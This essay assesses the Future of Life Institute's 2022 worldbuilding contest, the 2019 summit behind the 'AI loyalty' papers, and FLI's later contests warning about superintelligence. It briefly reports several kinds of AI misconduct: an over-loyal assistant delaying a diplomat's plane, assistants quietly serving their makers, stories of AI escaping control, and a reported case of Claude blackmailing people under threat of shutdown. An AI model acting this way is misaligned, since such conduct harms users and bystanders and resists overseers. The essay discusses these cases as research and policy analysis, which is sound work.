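FLI's comments on its contest were brief and positive. When entries closed, Jones wrote that the staff "couldn't be happier" with their number and range. In the newsletter that announced the results, Jones told the winners that their visions "have really inspired us". The Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) praised the entries' "imaginative solutions to daunting global problems". It also reported that seven of the 144 teams were youth teams with a teacher or parent as mentor, and that 18 teams won prizes. There were 18 ranked prizes, so two of the twenty finalists apparently won nothing, and the judges don't seem to have given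 any of their five discretionary prizes to a team without a ranked prize.

FLI does not appear to have published a formal evaluation of the contest against its four goals. The cost is easier to estimate. FLI spent $4.4 million on its activities in 2022, including about $484,000 (11%) on awards and prizes. The contest's advertised $100,000 in prizes was about a fifth of the awards and prizes spending and a little over 2% of the total, though staff time would add to the contest's cost.

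### The four goals, four years later

FLI wanted people to think about the future more positively, and the contest got at least some entrants to do so. It helped Mani's team imagine AI going well and gave Yass a possible answer to the rivalry between countries. Both were winners, and other entrants may have had a different experience. In its launch post, FLI had also hoped to "meaningfully influence perceptions and attitudes" on a larger scale. No public survey compared attitudes before and after the contest to show whether it did, and the podcast's known audience was small.

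The Future of Life Institute (FLI) hoped that entries would suggest policies it could investigate and then advocate. In its report for 2022, FLI described work on the EU's AI Act, on a US bill about preparing the government for global catastrophes, and on risk guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. It did not credit any of this work to a contest entry. Its work on the AI Act could not have started with one, because FLI had sent the European Commission its recommendations on general-purpose AI in August 2021, months before the contest opened.

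Some of FLI's later positions resemble the winning worlds. In an interview with Filan (2025), Aguirre said that FLI wanted compulsory licences for the most powerful AI systems and was funding work on the security and governance of computing power. Governments in "Peace Through Prophecy" control the supply of advanced chips, and the alliance in "To Light" inspects AI laboratories. But Wagner modelled his treaty on nuclear non-proliferation, and FLI has long worked on nuclear weapons issues, so he and FLI could have started from the same example. Aguirre did not mention the contest in the interview, though it was brief. On its project page, FLI still says only that it hopes the worlds "will inspire real-world initiatives".

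FLI also wanted ideas for projects to run or fund. Two projects clearly followed from the contest: the podcast and the Blue Sky script contest, which Jones called "very much a follow-up initiative". Both brought hopeful futures to a new audience, but neither put a proposal from one of the worlds into practice.

In 2022 FLI also set up a Futures programme under Emilia Javorsky, which uses storytelling, worldbuilding and forecasting to look for good outcomes and the policies that could lead to them. FLI presented it as a new initiative alongside the contest and did not say that one had led to the other. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) still lists worldbuilding among the programme's methods. The programme has also covered dangers, and the Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) singled out "Artificial Escalation", a story about the risks of combining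 AI with nuclear weapons.

The goal of finding new collaborators is the hardest to check, because people can work together without announcing it. The staff list in FLI's 2022 report includes no named member of the top eight teams, though FLI may have hired someone later. In the same year, FLI recommended a $1 million grant for CSER, one of the two Cambridge centres behind "Core Central". FLI did not connect this grant with the contest, and it already knew CSER, having listed CSER's Shahar Avin as a speaker at its 2019 summit. The contest did introduce FLI to people further away, such as Whitaker's team in Nairobi. FLI's page about positive futures lists nothing that it did with such teams after the podcast.

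FLI had hoped to use the winning worlds in its own messaging to describe what AGI could offer. But its page on positive futures uses Star Trek to argue for hopeful stories and describes none of the eight top worlds. By then, FLI's most prominent message was a warning, an open letter from early 2023 that called for a pause in AI development. Aguirre told Filan that FLI had taken "a little bit more of an advocacy role" since the letter. He still wanted a pause on AGI and didn't want anyone to build superintelligence without very strong guarantees of safety. He compared people trying to control a superintelligence to ten kindergartners who bring in a chief executive to solve their problems.

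### The summit that produced an idea

FLI had reason to expect more progress on the policy goal because one idea from its 2019 Augmented Intelligence Summit had reached academic publications and a government agency.

The summit ran from 28 to 31 March 2019 at a retreat centre in Scotts Valley, California, with Aguirre and Dempsey among its four organisers. In the announcement, the Future of Life Institute hypothesised that a varied group could develop a concrete and realistic vision of a good AI future that would inform policy, industry and research. It called the summit "an experiment to test" this hypothesis but did not say what result would count as failure.

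Aguirre remembered 40 to 50 participants. They all worked on one world, called Earth 2045, whose ground rules he later described as similar to the contest's. Gronlund (2019), in *AIS Program*, laid out the plan:

1. Groups of five to seven people invent a character and imagine a day in that person's life.
2. Each group takes one system, such as education or democracy, and asks what it would be like in 2045, why that matters and how the world got there.
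3. The groups combine their answers into one description with a single timeline.
4. Red teams attack Earth 2045, and blue teams defend it.
5. Participants play people who live in this world and try to achieve their goals, much as in Dungeons & Dragons.
6. Anyone with an idea for a real project pitches it in one minute, and groups form to develop the ideas and present them on the last morning.

The contest kept the day in the life and the timeline but had no equivalent of the last three steps. Nobody had to attack a team's world before the judges saw it, and teams didn't have to turn part of their world into a project that somebody could start the following week.

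In Earth 2045, people had AI assistants that worked only for them. On the Future of Life Institute (FLI) podcast, Aguirre compared these assistants to doctors, lawyers and financial advisers, who have a legal (fiduciary) duty to act in their clients' interest. An ordinary AI assistant has no such duty and may quietly serve the company that made it. Aguirre said this idea had led to "two published papers", and that FLI would not necessarily have thought along those lines without the summit.

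Aguirre did not name the papers, but two match his description in their authors, subject and dates. He wrote both with Dempsey, the law professor Harry Surden and the psychiatry professor Peter Reiner. *AI loyalty* (2020) introduced the concept about a year after the summit. *AI Loyalty by Design* (2021) developed it in a chapter for the Oxford Handbook of AI Governance.

In the first paper, an AI system is loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones obvious and puts the user first. Aguirre and colleagues thought that most conflicts come from how the company earns its money. They wanted the company's income to depend on whether people use the assistant, not on what it does for them. If someone asks an assistant to choose a kettle, a company that takes a 5% commission earns $5 on a $100 kettle and $1 on a $20 one, so it has a reason to steer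 the user towards the expensive one. A company that charges $10 a month earns the same either way.

An AI assistant can also be too loyal to its user. Stuart Russell, who spoke at the summit, had imagined a man who accidentally books his wedding anniversary dinner for the same evening as a dinner with a visiting secretary-general. His AI delays the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and his co-authors answered that a truly loyal assistant would reflect its user's manners and values, so it would consider other people because the user would. They also wanted assistants to give other people's interests a minimum weight and obey some hard ethical limits, but they admitted that bad people would still use loyal AI for bad purposes.

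They also doubted that companies would make loyal assistants without outside pressure, because customers have often preferred fast or free services. Among the legal options, they thought a requirement to consider loyalty or disclose conflicts of interest was reasonably promising. Consumer protection agencies might also treat a hidden conflict as a deceptive practice under their existing powers. Any law would still need a workable definition of a user's "best interest", which is difficult when a person's interests conflict with each other.

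The 2021 chapter applied the concept to AI doctors, lawyers and therapists. Such a system may involve three parties, because one company can build it and a business or public agency can run it for someone else. Aguirre and colleagues argued that the law should require loyalty in some of these settings.

FLI took the idea to the US government in 2022, when the loyalty of AI systems was one of three subjects it emphasised in advising NIST on the AI Risk Management Framework. Researchers are still discussing the idea. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) cites both papers, and Greenwood's *Loyal Agent Evals* (2026), part of a Stanford project on loyal agents, proposed a legal framework for evaluating AI agents. The Stanford project may have arisen independently of the summit, because lawyers had already proposed treating technology companies as "information fiduciaries", and the 2020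 paper built on that proposal. Outsiders cannot check who first suggested loyal assistants in Scotts Valley, because participants had agreed not to reveal who said what.

Even so, this result is much clearer than anything traceable to the contest, most likely because two of the summit's organisers took up the idea themselves. In 2022, most of the people with the ideas were outside FLI. Yass understood his demonstration better than anyone, but he did not have FLI's staff or its access to regulators, and FLI's staff had 144 entries to deal with. The contest might have led to more policy if FLI had chosen two or three proposals and paid their authors to develop them with its policy researchers.

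### From hopeful worlds to warnings

The Future of Life Institute kept running creative contests but changed what it asked for. Superintelligence Imagined, open from 31 May to 31 August 2024, asked entrants to explain, in any medium, what superintelligence is and how it might threaten humanity. According to the institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024), people who create AIs more capable than themselves in every way should expect to lose control "by default".

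The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published clearer judging rules for *Superintelligence Imagined* than it had in 2022. The most important of the brief's three criteria was how well a work conveyed the risks. The others were scientific accuracy and how easily the work could reach a large audience. The reading list included three articles by people who doubt the danger or collect objections to it, so that entrants could answer a sceptical audience. FLI later published individual judges' comments on each winner.

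Nine judges scored more than 180 entries. FLI had planned five prizes of $10,000, but it liked Suzy Shepherd's short film "Writing Doom" so much that it added a grand prize of $20,000. In the film, television writers have to make a superintelligence the villain of their next season. A newcomer with a doctorate in machine learning helps them work out why and how an AI would turn against people. The setting lets the characters raise a viewer's objections and argue about the answers.

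Another winner, Karl von Wendt's "The Great Plan", is surprisingly similar to "Core Central", one of the hopeful worlds of 2022. Its characters build data centres for a plan they do not understand and may not question, because a superintelligent AI has promised that it will benefit everyone. In "Core Central", governments hand more and more decisions to an AGI that thinks much faster than they do, and life improves. The two stories differ mainly in whether the AI deserves this trust, which people in either world would find hard to judge.

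The maker of a winning video in the 2024 contest, who uses the name Dr Waku, wrote that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio would probably not have taken part in the video without the competition.

In 2025 FLI ran a contest to promote Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*. In the Keep The Future Human brief, the organisers wrote that it was "time to close the gates on AGI and superintelligence" and asked for work that would spread the essay's ideas and move people to act. Aguirre and his colleagues at FLI judged the entries. The Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* (2025) reported more than 300 entries and five grand prizes. One went to a cooperative board game in which two players must find four ways to contain an AGI before six disasters happen. The others went to two interactive games, an animated film and a short story about an alignment researcher who is terrified that her own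 company will win the race to AGI.

| | Worldbuilding (2022) | Superintelligence Imagined (2024) | Keep The Future Human (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | AGI has existed for at least five years and the future looks bright | People will lose control of superintelligence by default | People should not build AGI or superintelligence |
| Task | Explain how the world got there | Explain the danger | Spread the essay's argument |
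| Entries | 144 | More than 180 | More than 300 |
| Prize money | Up to $100,000 advertised | $70,000 | More than $100,000 |

Entrants in 2022 had to include AGI, but by 2025 they had to engage with the case for never building it, or at least not yet. "Core Central" would have fit the later contest poorly, because its people live better once their governments adopt an AGI. "Peace Through Prophecy", which includes a treaty against powerful AI, would have suited it better.

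The premises conflict less than they seem to. FLI had said in 2022 that the worlds were not predictions, so it could ask what would have to go right with AGI without recommending that anyone build it. Someone could study all 144 answers, find that each depends on too much luck, and conclude that people should wait to build AGI.

The brief for the 2025 contest also called for visions of a good future with AI. It suggested a 3,000-word story about a person in 2050 who looks back on how humanity came to flourish, and it listed a possible special prize for the best positive vision. FLI's page on positive futures includes AI Pathways, a 2025 project by the Foresight Institute. One of the project's futures has no AGI, which FLI had required three years earlier. Instead, powerful but controllable AI tools speed up progress without replacing people.

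Aguirre has partly explained the change by saying why FLI wanted to warn people. He said in FAD Magazine that the public must understand what superintelligent AI could mean, and that art is a powerful way to teach it. He told Filan that FLI now pushes harder for the measures it thinks necessary because of the level of risk. But FLI did not mention the 2022 contest in either of the later briefs and has not publicly explained why it stopped asking contestants to assume that AGI exists and has gone well.

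### Do the stories change anyone?

The organisers of these contests all assume that stories affect what people believe or do. In its launch post, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) warned that vivid pictures of disaster can turn people against a technology, which it called undesirable. Its later contests rewarded vivid accounts of danger, and by 2025 it openly wanted people to oppose AGI. If FLI was right about how people react, those works may persuade partly through the effect it had warned about. This would be a problem even for someone who agrees with FLI about AGI, because if one film frightens people, the next may reassure them just as easily.

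FLI has not published a test of the claim. It collected comments on the 2022 finalists, but only from people who had chosen to read them, and it had no comparison group. In 2024 it advised entrants to test a prototype on their audience, but its results page gives only the judges' opinions. Diamandis sincerely credits Star Trek as an influence, but millions of other children watched it and did not found a space prize, so his example proves little.

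A proper test would not be difficult. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch "Writing Doom", a hopeful film of similar length and quality, or something unrelated to AI, then question all three groups straight afterwards and again a month later. Suppose 40% of people who see the unrelated film expect AI to improve their lives, and the hopeful film raises this to 45%. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 1,530 people in each group, or roughly 4,600 in total. Paying each person $5 would cost about $23,000, less than a quarter of the prize money that FLI advertised in 2022.

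The choice of questions would matter as much as the number of people. Yelizarova wanted audiences to see a future worth working for, not to conclude that "everything will be fine". A film could make people more optimistic but less willing to act, especially if it shows a world where alignment happened to be easy. The researchers would therefore have to ask viewers whether they would write to a politician, change career or support a particular law, and preferably check later who had done so.

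Discussion of how stories about AI affect their audiences has recently extended from people to AI models. If models imitate the stories they learn from, as Anthropic suggested in explaining Claude's blackmail, FLI's later contests may have done slight harm by paying for more stories in which AI escapes human control, though far too few to matter much. The effect of stories is easier to test on models than on people. A developer can train two copies of a small model on the same text, add hopeful stories to one and frightening stories to the other, and compare how they respond to a threat of being switched off.
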